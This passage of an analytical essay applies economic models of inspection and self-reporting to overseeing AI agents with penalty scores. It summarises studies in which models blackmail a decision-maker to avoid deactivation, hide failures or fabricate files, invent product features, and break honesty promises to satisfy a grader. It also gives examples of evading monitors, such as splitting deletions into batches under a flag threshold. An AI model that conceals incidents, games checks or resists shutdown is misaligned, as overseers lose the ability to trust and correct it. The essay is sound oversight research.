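The result changes if victims or witnesses report some incidents that no check has uncovered. Suspicion can then fall below the short-sighted cutoff while nobody is checking, and the data become useful. In the example, this requires reports of more than about 6% of incidents. An agent's own honest reports could have the same effect, so concealment also makes the overseer's other data less valuable.

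### How the wish to learn deters misconduct

So far the incident rate has been fixed, but Che and colleagues also let agents choose whether to misbehave based on how likely they think a check is. In the example, an agent with an opportunity to misbehave would face a check 32% of the time under the short-sighted policy and 80% under the best one.

Suppose that agents get two opportunities a week to misbehave in a risky spell and take them unless the chance of a check is at least 50%. The overseer can't commit to future checks. If all agents behaved, checks would find nothing and the overseer would stop, so some misconduct has to remain. Under the short-sighted policy, it settles at about 1.2 incidents per risky week and the overseer loses 2 hours a week, compared with 0.6 incidents and about 1.3 hours under the best policy. Agents misbehave less under the best policy because they know that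 an overseer who wants to learn will check even when the immediate benefit doesn't justify it.

Harsher penalties also reduce misbehaviour only under this overseer. Under the other two policies, the overseer checks less when the penalty is higher, and agents misbehave as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect in a game between an AI system that solves tasks and another that audits it. A larger penalty for the solver reduces audits but doesn't change the solver's behaviour, which depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

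The benefit of learning disappears if agents see the same detection data as the overseer. They can then work out *p* and misbehave less when suspicion is high and more when it is low. They adjust just enough that checking never saves more time than it takes, so the loss goes back to 2 hours a week under all three policies.

The agents in this model differ in important ways from an AI agent with a penalty score. There are a great many of them, each rarely gets an opportunity, none has a record of its own, and none considers how its conduct will affect later checks. An agent that guards its own score may remember its flags, so it knows some of what the overseer knows, and it also knows about the incidents it has hidden. The model fits better where thousands of separate runs of an AI system share one monitor and remember nothing of each other. But such runs would respond to the chance of a check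 now and not to the threat of closer review later.

### Random checks that no clean record removes

For AI oversight, the model supports randomly checking every agent at some minimum rate, however good its record. An agent's developer may update the underlying model, or its users may give it a new kind of work, and its past clean tasks are then weak evidence about the next one. If a rule let checking fall to zero, the overseer could not see that an agent had become risky. Several of the rules described earlier keep some review even at their lightest level, such as the audits in AWS's autonomous tier.

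The right minimum rate of checking depends on how quickly the overseer needs to notice a change. If a risky spell produces one incident a week, an overseer who checks a third of the work takes three weeks on average to find the first one. Checking a sixteenth takes 16 weeks, and checking 1% takes nearly two years. Risky spells in the example last less than seven weeks on average, so the overseer would miss about 71% of them entirely when checking a sixteenth of the work, compared with 31% when checking a third.

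The checks should be random because an agent or its operator could prepare for a predictable one. They also have to examine the work itself, because asking an agent whether anything went wrong, even at random times, adds little if the agent is willing to lie.

An overseer with several agents and a fixed number of review hours has to decide which agent to check next. Che and colleagues suggest giving each agent an index, defined as the highest price per hour of review at which checking that agent would still be worthwhile. The overseer checks the agent with the highest index and splits the time between agents that tie. An agent's index usually falls after clean checks and can rise again while the agent goes unchecked, until it gets another turn. The index is better than ranking agents by the probability of trouble alone, because a 60% chance of trouble matters more if the trouble is likely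 to last. The rule isn't always optimal for a small number of agents, but under certain conditions it is close to optimal in large systems.

### Secret scores and published rules

The result about agents that share the overseer's data supports keeping penalty scores private. An agent that knows its score is low can save its misconduct for times when the overseer is unlikely to check. But hiding the whole rule would weaken the incentive to take care.

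The same model contains a strong argument for publication. An overseer who could commit to checking just over half of the work, whatever the data showed, would deter all misconduct in the example without needing secrecy. The overseer would lose about 1 hour a week, compared with 1.3 hours under the best policy without commitment. Regulators often can't make such a promise credible, because it is tempting to cut inspections that never find anything. A company that oversees AI agents could make the promise more credible by building the minimum rate into its software, though someone at the company could still change the software. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* mentions another solution from the economics literature, delegating the checks to a supervisor with separate rewards. However, the supervisor and the agent might collude.

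Whether agents should learn about each check is a separate question. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) compares a regulator whose inspections are all public with one who publishes only convictions. The regulator pays a start-up cost to begin inspecting and gets a reward for each conviction. When only convictions are public, each one makes firms think that inspectors are active, so offending falls for a while and then gradually returns.

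When inspections are public, firms also know when inspections have stopped, and offending must then become common enough for the regulator to find it worthwhile to start again. Suppose a conviction is worth 10 to the regulator, starting up costs 3 and each inspection costs 0.5. Firms then offend 35% of the time after a period without an inspection and 5% of the time after a period with one. Dilmé and Garrett prove that publishing inspections raises average offending if the regulator deals with firms frequently enough. At lower frequencies, publishing can raise or lower it. AI agents act very often, so the frequent case probably fits them better, though an overseer of AI agents may care more about preventing harm than about convictions.

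Secrecy about checks also has a downside if agents conclude that there aren't any. Lukyanov (2025), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to do the job. The firm sees when an audit happens, even if the audit finds nothing. A missed audit suggests that the inspector is weak, though it gives no information about the firm's conduct.

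Suppose a working inspector audits half the time and a weak one a tenth of the time, and the firm starts out 80% sure that its inspector works. It puts the chance of an audit at 42%. After five periods without one, it is only 17% sure that the inspector works, and it puts the chance of an audit at 17% too. Under certain conditions, a long enough gap between audits leads every firm that isn't committed to compliance to violate, even if the inspector works and is trying as hard as possible. One clean audit can reverse much of this. In the example, it makes the firm 51% sure that the inspector works. Lukyanov doesn't show that such long gaps are likely, and in some cases the gap has to be very long.

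A sensible compromise for AI agents would be to publish the minimum rate of checks and what follows a flag, but keep the current score and the choice of tasks to check private. An overseer can show that the checks are real by publishing totals afterwards, such as 400 checks across all agents last month. The overseer can't keep the score private if it changes what an agent may do, as the AWS tiers do. For example, an agent that suddenly needs approval for every deletion can tell that it is under close review. The score is easier to hide when a higher penalty only means that someone reads more of the agent's logs afterwards.

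### How overseers relax

People relax without first calculating a cutoff. When users of Claude Code see so many requests that they stop paying close attention, Anthropic calls it approval fatigue. In the experiment described earlier, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, although the formal amount of checking stayed the same. The automated check blocked the same share of commands regardless of session length.

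Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Late in a session, the paid testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but the figures suggest that a late approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. An overseer who counts it as a clean check will become too confident.

Users also remove checks altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. For 43% of users, these rules covered programs that can run almost any code, which had much the same effect as allowing everything. People seem to look harder at decisions when they are fewer and larger. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, though some of those rejections must reflect taste and not safety.

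Some evidence suggests that experienced users don't simply become complacent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This works only for problems they notice. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

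AI overseers relax as well. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested six models in a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each agent knows one part of a password and can pay a coin to check another part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one, an agent chosen at random dies. Three of the agents ran on the model under test and the fourth followed a script. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with the same models without that memory:

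| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a partner that is always right | After one failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when the partner was always right. In most cases, a single early failure removed some of this trust, and ten correct games afterwards usually didn't restore it fully. Sonnet is an exception, as it made the same total number of checks with and without the failure.

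The timing of failures also affected which partners the models checked, though it hardly changed the total number of checks. Opus aimed 53% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 1 and 2, but 37% at one that had failed in games 1 and 5. For Sonnet the figures were 57% and 24%. An exponentially decaying penalty score would instead direct more checks at the partner that failed in games 1 and 5, because its second failure is more recent. An overseer who hands the review to an AI model therefore can't assume it will distribute checks as a written rule would.

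Less checking was a good choice in this game. GPT-5.1 checked little and earned the most, while Gemini 2.5 Flash checked constantly and earned the least. When its agents died, it was nearly always because nobody had submitted a password. But the partner was scripted and didn't exploit the lighter checks, as a self-interested agent might. The study was also small, with five runs per model for the always-correct partner and ten for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

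### Misconduct that changes form

Flags can also stop because the misconduct has changed into something the monitor doesn't recognise. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its violation, so that the regulator has to detect it again. Depending on the strength of enforcement, the firm complies from the start, stops once the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning the violation.

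A simplified example shows how the three outcomes arise. Suppose a violation earns a firm 10 a week until the regulator recognises it, the penalty is 30 and a redesign costs 5. If recognition takes less than 3 weeks, the violation doesn't pay. Between 3 and 3.5 weeks, the original violation pays but a redesigned one doesn't. Above 3.5 weeks, the firm redesigns every time. Cutting the recognition time from 8 weeks to 4 therefore doubles the number of cases from about 6.5 to 13 a year without stopping the violation. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where a partial investment in AI monitoring can add work without reducing harm. If the firm uses AI to make redesigns cheaper, the regulator needs even better monitoring to stop them. In the example, if a redesign cost 1 instead of 5, recognition would have to take less than 3.1 weeks.

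A companion article on competition law, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, separates detection from recognition, which depends on how fast an agency learns new patterns of conduct. An overseer of AI agents may also be slow to recognize new patterns. If a monitor flags any command that deletes more than 100 files, an agent that deletes them in batches of 50 will not be flagged until somebody updates the monitor. Checks for known patterns would miss this, but a person who reads a random sample of complete tasks could spot it.

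More flags don't help if nobody has time to review them. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are incidents, and a monitor flags 80% of incidents and 2% of harmless actions. That produces about 208 flags. If reviewers have time to check only 50, chosen at random, they find about 1.9 incidents on average. Flagging 95% of incidents would raise that to 2.3, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7. Jin and colleagues likewise conclude that when human review is scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

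## Whether AI agents respond to their record

The calculations so far assume that an AI agent weighs what it would lose by reporting an incident against what it would lose by hiding it, but real agents may not do this. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) notes that companies rely on much more than access permissions to restrain the employees they trust. An employee who could technically approve a dubious payment may hold back for fear of losing their job or reputation. Shajari argues that software agents don't inherently respond to career or reputational incentives.

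The objection is serious if the penalty score is meant to make the agent consider its future. It is weaker if the score works through training or through the company that runs the agent, because neither requires the agent to care about being flagged.

### Three routes from score to behaviour

An agent could reason about the rule while it works. To do so, it has to know the rule and roughly where its score stands, realise that the current incident would raise the score, and give some weight to oversight that mostly falls on later tasks. An agent with no memory between tasks knows its score only if somebody puts it in the prompt.

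Training can make agents respond to their record without any of this knowledge, as long as flags, or the delays they cause, affect which behaviour the developer reinforces. Suppose a developer tests many versions of an agent, each of which has ten incidents, and discards any version with more than five flags. The developer discards every version that reports all its incidents, because each collects ten flags. Versions that report nothing collect a flag only when a monitor catches an incident, so if the monitor catches 30% of incidents, about 95% of these versions survive. A version that had only three incidents and reported them all would also survive, so the developer is selecting for care as well as concealment.

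The operator can respond to the agent's record even if the agent can't. To do so, the operator needs a reason to care about the score, such as paying for the review hours, and some control over the agent's instructions, tasks or logs. It can then fix a recurring fault, stop giving the agent risky jobs, or narrow which events are logged as incidents.

An overseer could tell the routes apart to some extent. Removing the score from the prompt should change an agent's behaviour if the agent reasons about the score, but a habit from training would persist. An operator's response would appear as changes to prompts, task assignments and log settings.

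### Whose record it is

A penalty score must belong to someone or something, which is harder to identify for an AI agent than for a driver. An agent is a model plus its instructions, memory, tools and any helpers it starts, and all of these can change while the score stays the same. Zhang and Zhang (2026) study this problem for permissions in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* In one example, a user authorises a coding agent to find out why a test failed. The agent later adopts untrusted tool output as a standing rule, or hands the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. If the permission carries over in either case, it applies to an agent the user never assessed.

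Zhang and Zhang have the user set two limits at the start. The first is a list of acceptable changes. Any change not on the list suspends the agent's permission, even if its next action would be harmless. The second is a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time and can grow when it performs well. But good performance can't raise the ceiling, because the evidence of it (test results, error rates, task histories) often comes from the same session that would gain the extra authority.

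A ceiling on the access that a clean record can earn makes concealment less rewarding. An agent that hides its incidents might get lighter review of its file clean-ups, but a clean record would never earn it access to the live database. This guarantee is a theorem about a formal model, and it assumes that a monitor the agent cannot control judges every protected action correctly.

Any record is harder to apply after a model update. Under Shajari's approach, an agent's authority after an important update depends on evidence that applies to the changed system, not just on the agent's identity. If flags lapsed in the same way, an operator could clear a high score by updating the model.

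An operator could also replace the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for AI agents that sell services online. A good reputation is worth protecting because it attracts work, but an agent with more work can also take more in a single act of misconduct and then start again under a new name. Reputation deters misconduct only if the business the agent would lose, plus the cost of starting again, exceeds what it could take. A deposit that the agent forfeits after misconduct adds to this deterrent but makes honest work more expensive.

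The same comparison applies to the four-week rule. Suppose close review takes 5 hours of the operator's time a week, so a flag adds 20 hours, and setting up a replacement agent takes 2 hours. If new agents start on light review, replacing a newly flagged agent saves 18 hours. If they start with *L* weeks of close review, replacement takes 2 + 5*L* hours and saves nothing once *L* reaches 3.6 weeks. But every honest new agent then also requires 18 hours of close review. Attaching the score to the operator avoids this but, as noted earlier, gives the operator more reason to hide incidents.

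Changing an agent's prompt can matter as much as changing its model, so a record earned under one prompt may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under another. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 competed as sellers in 21 runs under each of two prompts. Both prompts set the goal of maximizing long-run profit. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of runs with the prompt that stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profitability, and in 29% of runs with the prompt that mentioned exploration and the fact that lower prices sell more.

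Fresh instances raise a different problem, because a score can predict their behaviour well without motivating any of them. If 1,000 runs share a model and a prompt, a flag on one is good evidence about the rest. But if the flag causes 20 hours of delay in total, spread evenly over the runs, each run loses 72 seconds. A run that cared only about its own delays would have almost no reason to hide an incident or prevent one.

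An agent that uses sub-agents may report honestly and still leave out an incident, such as a file deleted by a sub-agent, because it never learned of it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that a sub-agent has information its supervising agent lacks, partly because each can take in only a limited amount of text. If the flag for an incident goes only on the sub-agent's record, the supervising agent can start a new sub-agent with a clean one. If it goes on the supervising agent's record, that agent has a reason not to ask what happened. The overseer can remove this reason by logging both agents' commands in one place and putting the flag on the supervising agent's record whether or not it knew about the incident.

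An agent's record can become outdated even if the agent itself does not change. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from editing files to publishing them, where mistakes are harder to reverse. An approval can also become outdated before the agent uses it. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. Shajari's system assigns a new number whenever the agent's authority changes and rejects any order approved under an old number. A flag should likewise cancel any approvals the agent has obtained but not yet used.

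### Agents that know about checks

Telling an agent that somebody may check its work affects its behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds on earlier experiments in which AI models blackmailed a decision-maker who was about to deactivate them. Its prompts give the chance of an audit as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. The study reports results for Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Harmful behaviour fell by between 18 and 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose, and the models increasingly considered the probability in their reasoning.

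In the hide-or-report condition, the models behaved as if discovery would be bad for them, since a higher chance of discovery would not otherwise matter. But the mention of an audit may also have reminded them that the company would disapprove. In another condition, the prompt identified the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. Sonnet 4 then behaved about as well as it did under a high audit probability, R1 partly improved and Opus 4 hardly changed. Knowing that it was being watched may have been enough to make Sonnet 4 behave better.

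The study also included consequences for others, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other agent instances. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but didn't consistently change their behaviour. The study doesn't test a penalty score, because the audit probability doesn't depend on the agent's past and the abstract mentions no later increase in oversight. Blackmail is also very different from failing to mention a restored file.

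Experiments on pricing agents test repeated intervention, which is closer to history-dependent oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a market with two sellers. A regulator either logged the agents' actions, asked them to revise a price once, or vetoed the price. The best method depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and revision requests brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under all three methods.

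The agents' notes suggest that each model understood the rule differently. DeepSeek treated the regulator's price cap as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini stayed just under it, and Sonnet wrote as if it had discovered the right price from the market. If close review starts at a fixed penalty score, an agent might likewise keep its score just below that level, as GPT-5.4 mini did with the price cap. Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes, public justifications and a structured disclosure field. The disclosure field was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed how an agent had understood the rule.

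Garra's experiment compares a warning with a change in payoffs. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left some above the competitive benchmark. When the regulator deducted expected damages from the agents' profits, prices under the profit-protecting prompt fell close to the benchmark, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. (The damages rule comes from a 2005 model of cartels by a different Harrington from the one who proposed targeted inspections.) Adding a third seller that priced at random had the largest effect. Because the agents could see their own past profits, the damages gave them feedback on their choices, which a warning in the prompt can't provide.

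### Concealment without a penalty

An overseer who finds agents hiding incidents shouldn't assume that the penalty score made them do it. The 11 models that Guo and colleagues tested had no record to protect and faced no punishment, yet they often hid failures. The 200 tasks put an obstacle in the agent's way, and a second AI model judged whether the final answer disclosed it:

| Obstacle | Average share of cases with concealment | Range across models |
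|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 63% | 28–98% |
| The file lacks the needed information | 76% | 55–90% |
| The file won't open, but a similar one is nearby | 54% | 3–90% |
| There is no download tool | 72% | 30–98% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 61% | 0–83% |

In the third row, concealment means using the similar file without saying so. In the download tasks, agents wrote a fake version of the file and saved it under the requested name in 22% of cases when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the file didn't exist.

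The form of the request strongly affected how often the models concealed problems. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three of the models, concealment fell from 88% to 48% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 73% for Kimi K2 and from 88% to 53% for GLM-4.5. An explicit instruction not to guess and to report anything unusual also reduced concealment, but the three models still concealed problems in 25% to 50% of cases. These agents seem to have been trying to submit work that looked complete. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

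The same thing can happen in everyday use. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a working agent system and counted at least 28 cases within them in which an error never reached a person in a form they could act on. In the worst kind, the model turned the error into a fluent, plausible account for the user. This is one developer's experience with one system, but it shows how an incident can go unreported without any incentive to hide it.

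Pressure to perform had much weaker effects in a simulated trading firm. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, used Llama-3.3-70B for every role. Two traders each received a private signal about the market, chose whether to share it and later told a manager what position they held. A founder applied one of five levels of pressure. The lowest was indifference, and the highest was a threat to take capital from whoever came last in each round. The simulation recorded what the traders did, so the researchers could detect dishonesty without a judge.

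In one version, the traders' budgets depended on their true actions, so a false report gained them nothing. In the other, the manager divided the capital according to their reports, so lying could have gained them capital. Traders misreported their positions in 23 of 1,200 decisions in the first version and only 4 of 1,200 in the second. Zhang and colleagues consider this too few cases to explain why the traders were honest. In the first version, traders withheld a useful signal in 1.7% of decisions without pressure and 6.1% with it. Stronger pressure didn't clearly increase withholding further, and in the second version the difference between 3.3% and 4.1% could easily be chance.

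Guo's agents concealed far more than these traders did, probably because the tasks were so different. A trader could always state its true position and still complete its job, whereas an agent with a broken tool had to either admit failure or make something up. The coding agent that restores a deleted file can hide the incident without making anything up, just by not mentioning it. Neither experiment shows how often an agent would do that.

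At the trading firm, only 0.3% of the manager's messages explicitly threatened to take away capital. Yet once the founder attached consequences to performance, the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2. The gap was largest at the second-highest pressure level, and without that level the increase is uncertain. When an AI system decides how closely to review other agents, a person should therefore check how it divides its attention as well as what it writes about them.

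### A reputation that recovers

The closest test to a decaying penalty score comes from an online marketplace. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI merchants write product listings in competition with each other. The merchants could attract buyers by inventing features, and the platform saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. It gave each merchant a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, shown as a star rating, and updated it every round:

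new *r* = *r* + *ρ*(1 − *r*) − penalty,

with *r* kept between 0 and 1. The gap 1 − *r* works exactly like a penalty score with exponential decay, at a rate of *ρ* per round. A merchant with a lower reputation also made fewer sales.

Yang and colleagues compared four conditions on four models, with 30 merchants over six rounds:

- no penalty and no note
- no penalty, with a generic note asking the merchant to reflect
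- the penalty, with the same generic note
- the penalty, with a note that told the merchant to consider its own reputation and sales

The notes arrived only at the points where the fourth condition's reputation had fallen. The generic note changed the rate of invention by at most 4 percentage points, and adding the penalty to it made almost no difference. The note about reputation and sales had a large effect, although it didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the merchant's memory, invention fell by 57 points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 points for Llama-3.3-70B, the two models that had invented most. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

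Without that memory, the merchants became honest while their reputation was falling and went back to inventing features as it recovered. Forgetting is a simpler explanation for this than strategy, although the pattern resembles the on-off behaviour described earlier. An overseer who saw the same cycle in an agent might therefore do better to remind it of the earlier flag than to slow the decay.

In a separate condition, the prompt explained in every round how inventing features would lower the merchants' reputation and sales. The merchants often reasoned about correcting themselves but still invented about half of the features they added. They were also bad at exploiting the rule when told to. The platform ignored complaints below a certain rate, but merchants told to stay just within that limit badly overshot it and lost their reputation. The AI merchants were evidently not calculating thresholds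 the way the insurance models assume.

Even when the penalty didn't change the merchants' behavior, it protected buyers because dishonest merchants with low ratings sold less. Similarly, a penalty score could direct an overseer's attention to risky AI agents even if they never respond to it. However, the experiment doesn't show whether agents would hide incidents, because the complaints came from customers and a merchant couldn't keep them out of its record. It could avoid complaints only by making up less.

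Where agents report each other, they can also gain by getting rivals flagged. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that competed for users or for fish and could report each other for breaking the rules. Half the agents ran on models that the researchers had trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, or had told to win at any cost. When any agent named in a report was removed, the models trained on bad material filed many false reports in two of the three settings, and honest agents in those settings were removed almost as fast as the others. In the fishing simulation, the same models mostly reported accurately, probably because removing a competitor that overfished helped them.

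Ye and Steinhardt then kept a reliability score for each agent and lowered it by more with each repeated false report. Their best rule removed half as many good agents as the simple rule while removing bad agents at the same rate. This shows that a score can help sort agents, but it is weaker evidence that a score changes how they behave, since the main measure was which agents the rule removed.

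### What training teaches

The experiments above leave the models unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* tests what happens when audits affect training. One copy of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote programs or declined to answer. Another copy tried to write a test that would expose a mistake. Over 80 rounds, a controller used the results to choose among eight sets of rewards for the two copies.

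The share of tasks the solver answered wrongly fell from 62% to 29%. It stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed or when the solver trained alone. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Some of the improvement came from the solver avoiding tasks. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, the solver with adaptive rewards gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for one with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it also solved fewer tasks. The solver with the fixed reward solved at most 16%, so the one with adaptive rewards must have left at least 27% without a finished answer. In a separate run, a solver that trained alone and was rewarded for declining tasks ended up declining almost all of them. An agent whose training penalizes flags could also learn to avoid tasks, without ever seeing a penalty score.

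Training can also make an agent more responsive to whoever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded task performance and included no safety training. They gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task:

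| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Asking a model directly what it would do for a grader is less reliable, because it may recognise the question as a test. Using opposite beliefs also rules out the possibility that the model follows the grader only because it thinks the developer wants the same thing. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, while comparisons that left the grader out changed relatively little. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

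Højmark and colleagues count a monitor on a working agent as a kind of grader, so a model like late o3 might respond strongly to a penalty score even though it has no career to protect. It could well hide incidents if it believed that only a clean record counted, but it might report them if it believed that the overseer valued honest reports. Their results come from versions without safety training and from beliefs that the researchers had instilled, so a released model that reads about a rule in its prompt may respond less.

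Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that penalizing visible bad intent in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of the research literature found no experiment that gives an AI agent a lasting, decaying penalty score and then measures whether the agent hides minor incidents. The closest work is Yang's marketplace for the score and Guo's tasks for concealment. Combining the two would be fairly easy.

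The agent could work through a long series of file clean-ups in a sealed copy of a real project. Some jobs would contain traps, such as a folder that points to files the user still needs, so that small, repairable incidents happen regularly. A complete log outside the agent's reach would record every incident. The agent would keep its memory between jobs, see its current score and have to wait for approvals while the score was high.

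Random assignment to several conditions would separate the possible causes:

| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No score | How often the agent stays silent anyway |
| A score that changes nothing | Whether seeing the number is enough |
| A score that brings close review and fades quickly | The effect of a mild penalty |
| A score that brings close review and fades slowly | Whether a longer memory leads to more hiding |
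| Equally frequent close review at random times | The effect of review itself |

The researchers would measure care by incidents per job, avoidance by jobs declined, and concealment by the share of incidents that the agent reported. If the agent reports 60% of its incidents without a score and 50% with one, the experiment would need about 385 incidents in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one job in five produces an incident, that is about 1,900 jobs per condition, or more if incidents within the same series resemble each other.

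Another condition could use a 30-job clean period that restarts with each flag. An agent that reasons about its score should be less likely to report an incident on the 29th job than on the 2nd, because it has more progress to lose. Like the reversal among Dutch drivers, this pattern would be hard to explain by general caution or forgetfulness. If reporting fell equally on every job, the agent would more likely be reacting to the mention of penalties than to its own record.

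To test the training route, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, with review delays reducing the reward for only one. They would then compare how often each copy reports incidents when it sees no score. They would also have to check whether the agents recognised the clean-ups as a test, since an agent that expects to be graded may behave better than it would in real work.

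A sandbox can't show how operators would respond to the score. To find out, an overseer could introduce the score at some companies earlier than at others, as China's insurance regulator did with its premium reform, and compare each company's reports with full checks of a few randomly chosen weeks. If flags fell but the full checks found as many incidents as before, something would be keeping incidents out of the record. Each company's prompts and log settings might then show whether the operator was responsible.

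## Lighter treatment for self-reported and minor incidents

The company with the four-week rule treats a deletion the same way whether the agent reports it or a monitor finds it. It could shorten the review for agents that report their own deletions, say to one week. Reporting would then be the better choice for more agents, but they might also take less care, because a mistake they reported would lead to a shorter review. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an overseer can encourage self-reporting without weakening the incentive to take care if it lowers the penalty by the right amount.

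### The right size for a discount

In their model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines each person with probability *p* and fines the guilty *s*, so an offender pays *ps* on average. Suppose anyone who confesses before an examination avoids it and pays a smaller fine, *r*. A self-interested offender confesses if *r* is no higher than *ps*. If the two are equal, offending costs as much as it did before, so the same people offend, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. With a 30% chance of examination and a fine of 20, they are equal when the reduced fine is 6.

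The agent in the earlier hide-or-report example loses 7 on average by hiding an incident and 8 by reporting it. Suppose the overseer lowers the oversight cost of a self-report from 10 to just under 9 and leaves the cost of a discovered incident at 20. The agent now reports but still loses about 7 per incident, so it has about as much reason to take care as before. If the overseer lowers the cost of a self-report to 4, the agent loses only 2 per incident and has much less reason to take care.

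Kaplow and Shavell stress that self-reporting reduces the number of checks, but the reduction would be small for most AI agents. If 5% of tasks produce an incident and the overseer checks 30% of tasks, full reporting cuts the checks per 1,000 tasks only from 300 to 285. The bigger gain is that the overseer learns of all 50 incidents instead of the 15 that checks would have found.

The discount works only if hiding incidents stays risky. The overseer has to keep checking agents that report nothing, so self-reports can't replace random checks. The overseer also needs a good estimate of the chance of discovery, which may differ a lot between incidents. In the example, hiding an incident with a 10% chance of discovery gives the agent an expected loss of 3, so the agent reports it only if the oversight burden is 5 or less. With a 60% chance of discovery, the expected loss from hiding is 13, and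 the agent would report the incident even at the full burden of 10. Lowering the burden to 5 for every self-report gets the first incident reported, but it also cuts the agent's net loss from the second from 8 to 3, which gives the agent less reason to prevent incidents that it would have reported anyway.

If the examiner's checks miss a fifth of incidents, staying silent is less risky, so the discount for confessing has to be larger. The examiner can also find innocent people guilty. Once every guilty person confesses, anyone it punishes for staying silent is innocent. An overseer that combines an unreliable monitor with a harsh penalty for concealment could therefore punish mainly honest agents.

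### When leniency replaces compliance

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders make one decision and have no record to protect. Stafford adds self-reporting to Harrington's system, which has a good group and a bad group that is inspected more heavily. In that system, a disclosure can also affect later inspections.

A firm in this model can break the rules in two ways. A deliberate violation saves money, for example by sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill, and the firm can't get a lower fine by disclosing it. An inadvertent violation is an accident, such as a tank leak, and the firm discovers it only by paying for an audit. After repairing a leak, the firm can stay silent or disclose it and pay a small fine. If the firm is in the bad group, disclosing the leak also gives it a good chance of returning to the good group, unless an inspection finds a deliberate violation in the same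 period.

Under Stafford's illustrative settings, the regulator inspects 5% of the good group and 25% of the bad group per period, and a firm has a 5% chance of a leak. The fine is 1,000 for a deliberate violation, 10,000 for an undisclosed leak and 100 for a disclosed one. A clean inspection gets a firm out of the bad group 20% of the time, and a disclosure does so 80% of the time. Solving the model for two firms with different costs gives:

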